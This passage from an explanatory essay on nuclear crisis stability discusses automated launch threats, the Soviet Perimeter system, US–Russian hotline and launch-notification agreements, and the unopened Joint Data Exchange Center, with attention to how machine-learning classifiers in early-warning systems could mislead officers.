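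Rivals could not verify such a promise without access to secret software. A government might also fear that publishing its standard would show an enemy how much sensor damage would delay a response. A public rule could still be worth having without foreign verification, because a country's own officers, auditors and legislators could hold the military to it.

### Could automation make threats more effective?

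Leaders might break a promise of human control because automation offered them an advantage, a possibility Schwartz and Horowitz have examined. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, since carrying it out might be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a machine that will launch automatically makes the threat more credible, because it no longer depends on anyone's willingness to commit suicide.

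The Soviet Union built a system with some of these features, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. It monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and communication with the leadership failed, it passed launch authority to a junior official, so a person still had to authorize the launch. Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation. As Schwartz and Horowitz note, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system.

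Schwartz and Horowitz were more worried about automation as a tool of aggression. They surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that people controlled the Russian weapons, while others read that a system would launch automatically if Russian sensors and early-warning systems detected an intervention.

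Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the automated threat. The politicians were nine points more likely to support backing down. But on average the politicians did not find the automated threat more believable, which does not fit the theory well. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about a new technology or worried that nobody can bargain with a computer.

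The result for politicians is also less precise than the result for the public. If about 50 politicians read each version, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of around 20 percentage points, compared with about six for two groups of 500 members of the public. Participants were also told that the automated system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemy of that without revealing the software, and would have an incentive to bluff.

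Even if automation made threats more effective, it would remove the human judgment that stopped Cold War false alarms from escalating. In the Estonian scenario, a model that mistook a NATO exercise for an intervention could start a nuclear war, with no officer like Petrov to question it. The threatened country might also attack the sensors or the command system to disable the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves oppose automated launch because of the dangers of malfunction, hacking, automation bias and escalation.

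They propose a binding treaty against it, which members would also write into domestic law. They accept that compliance would be very hard or impossible to verify, but think a public commitment would make the consequences of cheating worse. They also recommend threatening sanctions against countries that build such systems, and making nuclear forces more likely to survive a first strike. This last measure would reduce the fear that led to Perimeter and make it easier for leaders to wait during a false alarm.

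### Hotlines and launch notices

None of these promises would help a government that had just lost a satellite and needed to know why. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to arrive and be translated. The following year, the two governments set up a hotline, at first using teleprinters, so that leaders could exchange written messages without relying on ordinary diplomatic channels.

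In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of a nuclear accident that could lead to an unintended detonation. The agreement also covers unidentified objects that appear on missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war. If a machine-learning model left a threatening object unclassified, officers could treat that as one reason to contact the other side under the agreement.

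A 1987 agreement created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, where staff exchange standard messages day and night. Since 1988 the two countries have had to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missiles. A warning crew that knows about a test in advance can expect to see the missile's plume, and this notice helps them explain the launch more than a better classifier could.

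Russia used the risk-reduction channel on 21 November 2024, about half an hour before it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement did not require notice for missiles of that range, but the Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, and the message made American crews less likely to mistake the launch for the start of a nuclear attack. It also showed that two governments on opposite sides of a war could still find such a notice useful.

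The main weakness of test notices is that an enemy could send a false one to gain a few minutes, so crews should check that the missile's path matches the notice. Notices must also reach the people who need them. Norway told Russia about its research rocket before the 1995 launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

The other nuclear rivals have less extensive arrangements. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the one India launched by accident in 2022. Their military hotline helped them arrange a ceasefire in May 2025. China and Russia have had a launch-notification agreement since 2009. China has no equivalent agreement with the United States, though it notified Washington before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in September 2024. Even a working line can go unanswered,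 as it did in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

### The warning centre that never opened

The United States and Russia once planned to share missile warning data. They tried this at the end of 1999, when many people feared that computers would misread the year 2000. Russian officers joined Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado Springs, where they watched the same data on missile launches, including the short-range missiles that Russia fired at Chechnya. If a computer had produced a false warning, officers from both countries could have discussed it in the same room.

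In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to build a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed it, and relations later worsened. In 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to revive the project, but the center never opened.

Neither government publishes its traffic on the remaining channels, so the table's entries for them are based on the terms of the agreements, official statements and the apparent lack of any announced withdrawal.

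| US–Russian arrangement | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Direct messages between leaders | Apparently still available |
| Accident agreement, 1971 | Notice of accidents and unidentified objects | Apparently in force, with no end date |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Exchange of official notices at any hour | Apparently still open |
| Launch notifications, 1988 | Notice of long-range ballistic missile launches | Apparently in force; Russia said in 2023 that it would continue |
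| New START notifications, 2010 | Data on the number and location of nuclear forces | Ended; Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 | Shared data on missile launches | Never opened |

A shared centre would give a worried government stronger evidence than a message. If Russian radars showed an American missile, Russian officers could see whether American satellites had detected a launch, and ask the people beside them about it. But a country planning an attack could remove its own missiles from the shared data, so Russian officers could never treat an empty screen as proof of safety. It might still give them a reason to check their radar again.

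Sharing data could also reveal how well each country's sensors work. The 2000 plan limited this problem by having each side process its data before sharing them. With learned models doing more of the processing, a new centre would need to label each result as coming from a model or from a direct sensor detection. Otherwise, one country could mistake the other's false track for independent confirmation.
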